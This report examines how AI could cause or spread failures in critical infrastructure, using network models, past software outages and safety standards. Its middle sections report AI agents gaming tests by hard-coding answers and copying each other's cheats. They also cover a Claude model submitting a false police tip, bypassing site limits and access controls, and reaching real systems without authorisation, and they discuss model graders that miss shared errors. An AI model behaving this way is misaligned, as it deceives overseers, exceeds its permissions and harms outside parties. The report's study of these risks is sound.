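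The model has two networks, A and B, with randomly placed links inside each. Each node in A is paired with one node in B. A node works only if it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network and its partner also works.

1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. Network A breaks into pieces, and every node outside the main piece stops working.
3. The partners of those nodes in B stop too, so B loses more nodes and breaks up in turn.
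4. Nodes cut off from the main piece of B disable their partners in A, and the process repeats until nothing more fails or almost nothing is left.

A single random network whose nodes have k links on average keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. Two interdependent networks need about 2.46/k to survive. With four links per node, a single network therefore keeps at least a small main cluster until 75 per cent of its nodes have failed, while the pair collapses at about 39 per cent. The collapse is also abrupt. Just before the threshold, about 31 per cent of all nodes still work, but a slightly larger initial failure leaves practically none working.

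Buldyrev and colleagues also found that well-connected hubs protect a network much less when it and another network depend on each other. Hubs keep a single network connected when nodes fail at random, but in a pair of interdependent networks, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a later review of such models, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, including Buldyrev (2020), warn that the models show possible mechanisms and do not predict how any particular infrastructure will behave. This matters because models with more realistic physics can give the opposite result.

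When a line in a power grid fails, its power shifts to parallel lines and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) simulated the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes, coupled to a communications network of nearly the same shape. In the simulation, a control centre could use the communications network to detect overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed.

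Korkali and colleagues made 5 per cent of the nodes fail at random and varied how many grid nodes had a communications link. More links made the grid more robust, both when the communications equipment had reliable batteries and when it sometimes lost power along with the grid. More links did harm only in a version where the loss of a communications node immediately shut down the generators and cut off the customers at the matching grid node. They regard that version as far from normal industry practice.

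Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, also included power flows and still found that dependence in both directions can cause cascades, though a good control policy limited them. Together, these results suggest that the danger depends largely on what the equipment does when its controller stops responding. If an AI tool crashes and the pumps keep running at their last safe setting, the crash may do little harm. If the pumps stop, the model of Buldyrev and colleagues becomes more relevant.

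In the simulation by Korkali and colleagues, the control centre chooses the best available action whenever it can reach the equipment. A faulty AI controller, however, could stay connected and send the wrong commands to every pump it controls. The links that help to stop a cascade would then spread the error.

### A thousand utilities and one flaw

Systems can also fail together because they share a flaw or a supplier, without one failure causing another. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple, invented example shows how much difference it can make.

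Suppose a country has 1,000 utilities, each with a 1 per cent chance per year that its AI system fails and stops the service. If the failures are independent, about 10 utilities fail in a typical year, and more than 25 fail in fewer than one year in 10,000. Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same system, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw stops the service at all of them. The average is still 10 failures a year, but about 99 years in 100 have no failures and one has 1,000.

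A utility that fails can borrow repair crews, generators and water tankers from its neighbours, unless they have failed too. To represent this, suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of utilities that fail in a year. The expected harm is the average of that square, which equals the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its average. With independent failures, the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, so the expected harm is 9.9 + 10² = 109.9. With the shared flaw, it is 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000, about 91 times as much.

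The table adds a case between these two. In it, ten suppliers each serve 100 utilities, and each supplier independently has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flaw that stops all its customers.

| Arrangement | Average failures per year | Utilities that one flaw can stop | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent systems | 10 | 1 | 109.9 |
| 10 independent suppliers | 10 | 100 | 1,090 |
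| 1 supplier | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The factor of 91 depends on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so it is not an estimate for any real country. If harm were proportional to the number of failures, all three arrangements would be equally bad on average. If harm grew with the number of failures raised to the power of 1.5, the single supplier would be about ten times worse than independent systems.

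The manager of one of these utilities would have no reason to notice the danger, because the utility's own chance of failure is 1 per cent in every row. Choosing the popular system, which may well be the cheapest, could be sensible for each utility and still add to a societal risk that nobody accounts for.

A good operating record would not reveal the danger either. Thirty years without a failure would add up to 30,000 utility-years of reliable service. If the systems were independent, the rule of three would put each utility's failure rate below one in 10,000 per year. But if they share one flaw, the record amounts to a single 30-year test. A flaw with a 1 per cent chance of causing a failure each year has a 74 per cent chance of causing none in that time.

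*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, treats shared models as one of the main ways failures could spread through infrastructure. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that one compromised model could affect many operators at once. Reliance on common suppliers is an old problem, but they think AI makes it worse because so many products use the same few general-purpose models. Pendleton and colleagues also worry about concentration in "a handful of private companies", and say that several large cloud outages have already shown the danger.

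### Different models, similar mistakes

In the table, ten suppliers are much safer than one because their flaws are independent. Several studies of language models give reason to doubt that AI suppliers' flaws would be independent.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models agreed on 60 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

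Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same underlying design. Accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A utility that buys two excellent models from competing firms may therefore get less protection than it expects, although better models don't necessarily fail together more often, because they make fewer errors overall.

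The same problem arises when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several companies to grade other models' answers. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. If a utility had a second model check the first one's switching plans, the second model could miss errors that it would have made too.

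How often each pair of machines fails together doesn't determine how often the whole group does. For example, the failures of three machines could depend on two fair coin tosses. Machine A fails when the first coin lands heads, and machine B fails when the second does. If machine C fails when the coins match, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If C fails when the coins differ, the three never fail together. In both cases, the failures of any two machines are statistically independent.

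Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers to measure how often the whole group failed together. Every model was wrong on 5.2 per cent of the 330 problems that all of them attempted. A statistical model based on how often pairs failed together predicted about 2.1 per cent, so it underestimated the shared failures by a factor of about 2.5. The 5.2 per cent represents only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key could change the result considerably.

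Some of these shared failures probably occur because the problems are hard. Infrastructure operators still face the risk, because if a rare ice storm is hard for every model to forecast, every model may fail in the same storm. But exam questions are very different from pump controls. A load-forecasting model that learns from one town's demand might make quite different mistakes from the next town's model, unless both rely on the same faulty weather data.

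Insurers have begun to worry about this too. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a report with Zurich Insurance Group on how seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report warns that a business with several AI providers may still lose them all at once, because the providers often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions.

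### Cheating that spreads

The models in these studies answered separately. When AI agents work together, one agent's bad behaviour can also influence the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could respond honestly, by reporting the fault or submitting a correct program that failed the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected.

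Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of submitted work. The record automatically labelled any program that passed the tests as "accepted". Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. But agents can also learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest program can pass, which may explain why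 so many copied it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and no work was labelled as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent.

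More encouragingly, none of the agents in these networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its record contained an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models resist copying may depend on the setting.

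Vaid's experiments used only programming problems, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They are good evidence that agents can pass on bad behaviour, but not that agents in a waterworks would do so. The most similar risk in infrastructure might be a team of maintenance agents that share a log. If one agent records an inspection that nobody carried out, and the software accepts the entry, others might do the same. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this, since most of Vaid's agents behaved well alone.

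### Too fast for the operator

A person who notices an error in time can often prevent the harm. If a controller sends a command every two seconds, and an operator needs three minutes to notice an alarm, find its cause and step in, the controller will have sent 90 commands before the operator acts. Thapa and colleagues call this problem the speed-oversight gap. They also warn that automatic protection systems might react to one another and amplify a disturbance they should have reduced.

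Speed can also make infrastructure safer. Protective relays disconnect faulty power lines in a fraction of a second, and a grid would be far more dangerous if they waited for human approval. But a relay has one narrow job, which engineers can test thoroughly. An AI agent with broad authority could make many more kinds of mistakes just as quickly.

People can also fail to stop an error that develops slowly. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI assistant that advises a grid operator using manuals, maintenance records and notices from suppliers. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, who is tired, short of time and used to good advice, accepts the recommendation. The operator has the authority to refuse it but no good reason to at the time. Other software then reuses the same false information,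 which makes the fault harder to find.

AI may also be least reliable when the stakes are highest. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems designed for familiar, statistical uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and crises that go beyond the assumptions used in training. A controller that works well on 3,000 ordinary days could fail on the day a storm has already brought down several power lines. Its average error rate would then seriously understate the risk.

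There is little direct evidence about cascades involving AI. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, only 23 dealt with failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities for attack and defence. They say these numbers show what people have written about, not how often incidents happen. The mechanisms are plausible, but nobody can yet say how much they add to the risk.

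### Forgetting how to do without it

An error does more harm the longer it takes people to restore the service. Operators who have switched the grid by hand every week for ten years can probably do so again when their AI tool fails, but those who last did it in a training exercise two years ago will be slower and make more mistakes. Eventually the utility may retire the old control panels and not replace the people who knew how to use them. Each step saves money while the AI works, and few people may notice the change until the AI fails.

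Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, raises the possibility that an AI supplier fails in a market downturn and its product becomes unavailable overnight, which could happen even if the supplier's model made no mistakes. Lee asks whether operators could still run their plants manually or with older systems.

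Lee also thinks AI will make it harder to find out what went wrong after an incident, because it adds automated decisions to plants that many owners already monitor poorly. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and so has an interest in persuading companies to buy more monitoring. Dragos reports that industrial organizations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware attacks in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Companies that pay for good monitoring probably also have better engineers, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

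### Electricity for the AI that helps to run the grid

AI also depends on infrastructure. Pendleton and colleagues point out that data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications links to their users. If a grid depends on AI, the two therefore depend on each other, much like the paired networks that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled.

Suppose a storm brings down both a power line and the cable that connects a utility's control room to a distant data centre. The operators lose their AI tool just as the damaged grid becomes hardest to manage. If they restore power more slowly without it, the batteries at more phone masts run out, and repair crews find it harder to coordinate. The outage lasts longer because the operators depended on the AI, even though it made no error.

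How serious this is depends on where the model runs and how it is powered. A small model on a control-room computer with its own battery does not need the cable. A data centre with backup generators can also keep running through a power cut, as the communications equipment did in the most favourable version of the Polish simulation, but a utility cannot use the data centre if it cannot connect to it.

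### When AI prevents more failures than it causes

AI can also make infrastructure safer. Pendleton and colleagues list faster recognition of weaknesses in computers and industrial equipment as one of its benefits. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says AI may give operators more capable systems and better tools to detect and respond to cyber threats. Thapa and colleagues add that it can help staff sort alarms and investigate unusual readings. If a model detects from a pump's vibrations that a bearing is wearing out, engineers can replace it before the pump fails.

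The example of the 1,000 utilities can show when such a benefit outweighs the danger of a shared flaw. Suppose each utility has a 1 per cent yearly chance of failing from ordinary causes, and a shared AI tool halves this by finding faults early. The tool then prevents an average of five failures a year, but it also carries some chance of a flaw that stops all 1,000.

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the tool reduces expected harm as long as the yearly chance of the flaw is below about one in 200. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the chance has to be below about one in 12,500, and nobody could demonstrate a chance that low by waiting to see whether the flaw appears. If the flaw could stop only 100 of the utilities, the limit in the squared case would rise to about one in 140.

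## What have past failures of shared software shown?

The flaw that stops a thousand utilities at once is hypothetical, but conventional software has caused similar failures. Investigators have documented three in detail: the North American blackout of 2003, the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 and the Amazon cloud outage of 2025. None was an AI failure, because the programs at fault followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. These cases show what can happen when software that many people rely on makes a mistake, but not how often AI will make one. A fourth case, which Anthropic reported in October 2026, involved AI but did very little harm.

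### Ohio without alarms

On August 14, 2003, the alarm software stopped working in an Ohio control room run by FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the software stalled at about 14:14 while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until it overflowed the available memory. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements, but operators can't watch thousands of readings at once and depend on alarms to direct their attention. When no alarms sounded, they assumed that nothing was wrong. FirstEnergy had not set up a separate alarm to alert them if the alarm system itself failed.

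At 14:41 the server that ran the alarms failed as well. A backup server took over automatically, as designed, but it also took on the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both failures and restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, so they believed they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The computer staff had not told the operators about the failures and did not ask them whether the alarms were working again.

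The operators had other clues. Their screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds but sometimes took up to 59. Pens on several paper charts drew flat lines, repeating the last valid measurement. A neighbouring utility telephoned at 14:32 to say that a major line had switched off and on again, but FirstEnergy had no record of it. The operators judged such reports against their own outdated information and discounted them.

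A large generating unit on FirstEnergy's grid had already shut down at 13:31. At 15:05 a high-voltage line touched a tree and switched off, which meant that some further failures would dangerously overload the grid. The operators needed to act but did not know they had lost the line. Two more high-voltage lines then touched trees and switched off, and smaller lines began to fail under the extra load. At 16:06 another major line failed, and the collapse spread too fast for anyone to stop it. About six minutes later the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

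A regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to provide a second check. But its own software for estimating the state of the grid was not working properly that afternoon, and MISO could not fully identify the danger until 16:04, two minutes before the final collapse began.

The alarm software was only partly to blame. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry body that then set voluntary standards for the grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, not to "inanimate events" such as the alarm failure. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines. After losing the generating unit, it did not check whether its grid could survive another failure, and it did not routinely make such checks. If the trees had been trimmed, the alarms might have failed for an hour without any customer noticing. But the alarm failure took away the operators'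 best chance to correct the earlier mistakes. The harm from a software error in a control room therefore depends partly on what else has gone wrong, which no test of the software alone can measure.

The task force made 46 recommendations, according to eWeek. The most important was to make the reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for breaking them. Congress passed a law to do this in 2005, and the first mandatory rules took effect in 2007. The task force also wanted better training and certification for operators, according to ACHR News (2004).

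### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Companies buy CrowdStrike's Falcon software to protect their computers from hackers. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, where a crash stops the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a configuration file to help Falcon gather data on possible new attack methods. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of "regular operations".

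Sologic, a firm that teaches people to investigate failures, explains in a worked example that one part of Falcon expected 21 values while another supplied only 20. When the new file required Falcon to check the 21st value, Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Many computers then restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

The mismatch had been in the software for months. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon had never needed to read it, and CrowdStrike's tests missed the problem for the same reason. Falcon had run smoothly with the old files, but that provided almost no evidence about how it would run with the new one, as with the unused maintenance mode in Ladkin and Littlewood's example.

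TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number of affected Windows systems at more than 8 million. Microsoft estimated 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Yet the outage disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare around the world, as Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports. Large organisations that provide important services are the most likely to pay for this kind of security software, so the small share of computers affected included many that other people depended on. The share of machines that use a product is therefore a poor measure of how much damage a flaw in it could do.

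Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. This is direct evidence that using a variety of systems can limit a common-cause failure, at least when the systems differ in the part that contains the flaw.

CrowdStrike later added a check on the number of values and began to release such files in stages. SecurityWeek reports that it also promised to work with Microsoft on more reliable access to the Windows kernel. Its customers had made a reasonable choice in installing Falcon, which may well have prevented many break-ins, but probably few had considered that their competitors, suppliers and banks could all fail on the same morning.

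### An empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of October 19, 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in Northern Virginia, the company's most popular region. Computers find a service through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that converts names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the entry for DynamoDB became empty.

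AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, far too many to update by hand. One program regularly draws up a new plan of addresses. Three copies of a second program apply the plans, each in a separate location so that the work can continue if one fails. That night two copies interfered with each other.

1. Copy A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, started to apply it and ran into unusual delays.
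2. Copy B applied a much newer plan to every address and then started to delete old plans.
3. Copy A, whose check was by now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. Copy B deleted that old plan, which removed every address in the entry.

The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the three copies could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. If AWS had used only one copy, this failure could not have happened, but losing that copy would have stopped all updates. Like FirstEnergy's backup server, the extra copies protected against a machine breaking down but not against a mistake in the design they all shared.

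The engineers restored the entry at 2:25 a.m., but by then the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. EC2 has to renew a record for each of its physical servers every few minutes, and it uses DynamoDB to do so. Many of these records had expired by the time DynamoDB returned, and EC2 had so many to renew at once that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

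New virtual computers then started without working network connections. Automatic health checks gave conflicting results for healthy equipment, removing it from service and then putting it back. This overloaded the health checks and triggered another automatic response, which took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 the engineers switched that response off, and the errors stopped. Thapa and colleagues warn that protective systems could amplify a disturbance in this way.

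Virtual computers already running when the outage began kept running because they did not need a renewed record. This supports the conclusion from power grid simulations that much depends on what equipment does when it loses contact with its controller.

A smaller failure that night may be more relevant to AI. AWS's customer support website had switched to another region as planned. It was designed to bypass the program that supplies account information if that program failed to respond. The program did respond, but with invalid information, and the website locked out legitimate customers. Engineers often plan for components that stop working, but those plans can miss a component that keeps running and gives wrong answers, which is how AI systems commonly fail.

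The outage affected most AWS services in the region, according to InfoQ (2025). *AWS Outage*, from heise online, reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. The outage also affected some customers elsewhere, because parts of other regions depended on a sign-in service in Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies.

AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would add tests of EC2's recovery and limit how much capacity the health checks can remove. It did not propose going back to updating the records by hand.

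### Repair and recovery

In all three cases, people waited much longer for their services than engineers needed to fix the first error, or would have needed if they had known about it.

| Failure | Time to correct the first error | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | Not corrected before the blackout | Up to 4 days in parts of the United States, more than a week for full power in Ontario |
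| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | About 99 per cent of computers within 11 days |
| Amazon, 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14.5 hours for most services |

The CrowdStrike figure comes from the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), which compares how many Windows machines were in contact with the company before and after the update. That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the recovery was practically complete by then. But the figure covers only computers, and an airline with working computers may still have crews and aircraft in the wrong cities.

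Recovery was slow for a different reason each time. A power company has to restart its power stations and reconnect customers gradually to keep supply and demand in balance. CrowdStrike withdrew its file quickly, but a computer that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so somebody had to repair it by hand. At Amazon, correcting the DNS entry took less than a fifth of the outage, and engineers spent the rest dealing with the empty entry's effects on other services. A utility that could replace a faulty AI model within five minutes might therefore still need days to restore its service.

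### From ordinary software to AI

Hardly any of this damage depended on how the programs made their mistakes. If an AI agent had managed Amazon's DNS records and deleted the same entry, EC2 would have failed in the same way. This suggests that an AI error in a similar position could spread just as far, and that correcting the model would not end the harm.

These three failures can't be used to estimate how likely such an error is. People study them because they were disasters, while nobody writes a public report about the thousands of updates that cause no trouble. Even a complete count would give the failure rate only for conventional software, and the rate for AI might well be different.

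AI could make failures like these harder to diagnose and fix. CrowdStrike's engineers could find the missing value and add a check for it, and Amazon's engineers traced the trouble to the DNS entry within 50 minutes. But the cause of a neural network's mistake may be spread over millions of numbers, with no single line of code to correct.

In another respect, AI might do less damage. The faulty file created the same conditions for a crash on every computer that received it and ran the affected software. Copies of an AI model that advise different utilities receive different data, so they might make mistakes on different days, when neighbouring utilities could still help. This advantage would be lost if the same storm or false bulletin misled all the copies.

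AI might also have prevented the blackout. A system that compared the flat charts, the slow screens and the telephone calls could have warned FirstEnergy's operators that something was wrong. A much simpler program could have done the same by sounding an alarm whenever the alarm software stopped, and engineers could have tested that program far more thoroughly than the AI.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

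The first three failures were large but did not involve AI. The episode that involved AI occurred on July 18, 2026, while Anthropic was running an automated test of its model Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the page contained no description.

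The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A false homicide tip is arguably destructive, but the model evidently did not apply the rule that way. This is a small example of how hard it is to list in advance everything that can go wrong. The people who wrote the list had thought about the risks of the open web and still left out an action that almost anyone would have forbidden if asked.

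The police marked the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. Anthropic informed them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police described the delay in detecting and reporting the tip as two months and called it "unacceptable".

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or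 local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it makes the judgement hard for outsiders to check.

The company had already reported more serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic and its partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error gave them real internet access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only after it came across more transcripts in August.

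Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is encouraging that it found all four, but Claude may overlook its own misconduct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders tend to miss mistakes that they would make themselves, and a reviewer that considers an action harmless may not report it.

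FirstEnergy's operators did not realise for more than an hour that their alarms had failed, but the problem became obvious when 50 million people lost power. An AI action that causes no visible damage can go unnoticed for months. Police expect false tips and look out for them, whereas an engineer reading a waterworks' maintenance log has less reason to suspect that an entry is invented.

Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the company intends to keep it off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches Claude bypassing site limits.

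### Seven outages in seven days

In November 2026 a series of failures led many people to suspect AI. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes them. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11. On November 13 a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble on November 16, as did Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) the next day.

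The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident. Microsoft traced its outage in part to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun to install in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

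Such a cluster can also occur by chance. Suppose outages of this size happen independently, at an average of two a week. Seven or more would then occur in about one week in 220, which means a roughly one in five chance of such a week in any year. The average is invented, but the calculation shows that a bad week is weak evidence of a common cause. Once reporters are looking for outages, they are also more likely to report ones they would otherwise have ignored.

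AI played an indirect part in at least one of the failures. It had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations hurried to install the fixes before hackers could exploit the flaws. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said that the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account.

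A rush to fix systems is a different kind of common cause from a flaw in a shared product. If AI finds a flaw that thousands of organisations have in common, they may all have to change their systems in the same few days, with less time for testing, and each can break something different. That doesn't make it wrong to look for flaws, because attackers may find them anyway. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not yet as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. If he is right, organisations will have to make hurried changes like these more often.

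### Failures traced to an AI decision

Nobody has traced any of these large outages to a decision by an AI system. The Amazon outage comes closest, because an automatic program deleted the entry without human approval, but the program was following fixed rules. The cases in Anthropic's reports did involve decisions by AI models, but none caused a large infrastructure failure.

This doesn't establish that AI has never caused such a failure elsewhere. Even if it never has, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because AI has directly controlled equipment like that at Fadhili only briefly and in few places. If 100 plants had each run an AI controller for a year without a serious failure, the rule of three would show only that the rate was probably below 3 per cent per plant per year. A country with 1,000 such plants could still have up to 30 serious failures a year.

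Investigators may also struggle to recognise an AI failure. The task force could reconstruct FirstEnergy's afternoon minute by minute from computer and telephone records. But if an operator accepts a poor switching plan from an AI tool and a line overloads an hour later, the logs may show only that a person switched the line. Unless the utility has kept the plan and the data the tool used to produce it, investigators are likely to name operator error as the official cause.

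## Should AI in infrastructure meet a stricter standard?

AI controllers only build a long operating record once plants use them, so utilities must decide whether to install them, and somebody must choose a safety standard, while there is still little evidence. The standard could hold AI to the limits that already exist for dangerous equipment, require only that it do better than whatever it replaces, or set a tighter limit for AI alone. Some people think the choice matters less because existing rules and cautious buyers already provide much of the protection.

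### The limits engineers already use

Khlaaf and Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI must meet the limits societies have already accepted for equipment whose failure can kill. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry. Their main subject is military AI, but they also apply the argument to critical infrastructure. Their example of an existing limit is the safety integrity level (SIL), a rating for protective functions such as an automatic shut-off valve. The rating depends on how often the function may fail when it is needed.

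| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 30,000 |

The first three columns come from Khlaaf and Myers West. The last column gives a rule-of-three estimate of how many realistic trials an engineer would have to run without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system meets the less strict limit of each level.

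Suppose a chemical tank at a waterworks would overflow once every ten years without protection, and the regulator tolerates one overflow in 20,000 years. The shut-off has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail only once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3. This requirement depends on the tank and the people near it, so it stays the same if an engineer replaces the old shut-off with one that uses AI, and setting it takes no new theory of AI safety. About 6,000 failure-free trials would show that the new shut-off meets the requirement.

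Khlaaf and Myers West also care about who chooses the limit. They cite Starr, who compared voluntary and involuntary risks, for the view that in a democracy technical experts should only measure a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide whether to accept it. They complain that AI companies now do both, and that the companies' safety frameworks rely on undefined words such as "catastrophe" where an engineer would expect a number. This argument is strong because a company that profits from a product has an interest in finding its risk acceptable, even if everyone who works there is honest.

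They are less convincing when they reject comparisons with human performance. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on comparing averages. A tired operator may misread a gauge, and colleagues know to watch for it, whereas an AI system might fail on a combination of readings that no person would find difficult. But anyone deciding whether to use AI to replace or assist a plant's operators still needs to know if those operators make a dangerous mistake every few months.

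Existing limits also fit some uses of AI much better than others. A shut-off has clearly failed if it doesn't close the valve. Failure is harder to define for a tool that recommends switching plans to a grid operator, so engineers would first have to decide which bad recommendations count as failures. A limit for each plant also doesn't cover a flaw that many plants share, as the example of the 1,000 utilities showed.

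### Better than what it replaces

Some regulators use the existing system as the standard. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", which requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions it as a forerunner of how many AI companies now judge their models.

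The case for this rule is that an operator who rejects a new system usually keeps the old one. In the flood pump example, rejecting the AI controller because it sometimes fails would mean three more floods in ten years, and people living beside the river would have good reason to object.

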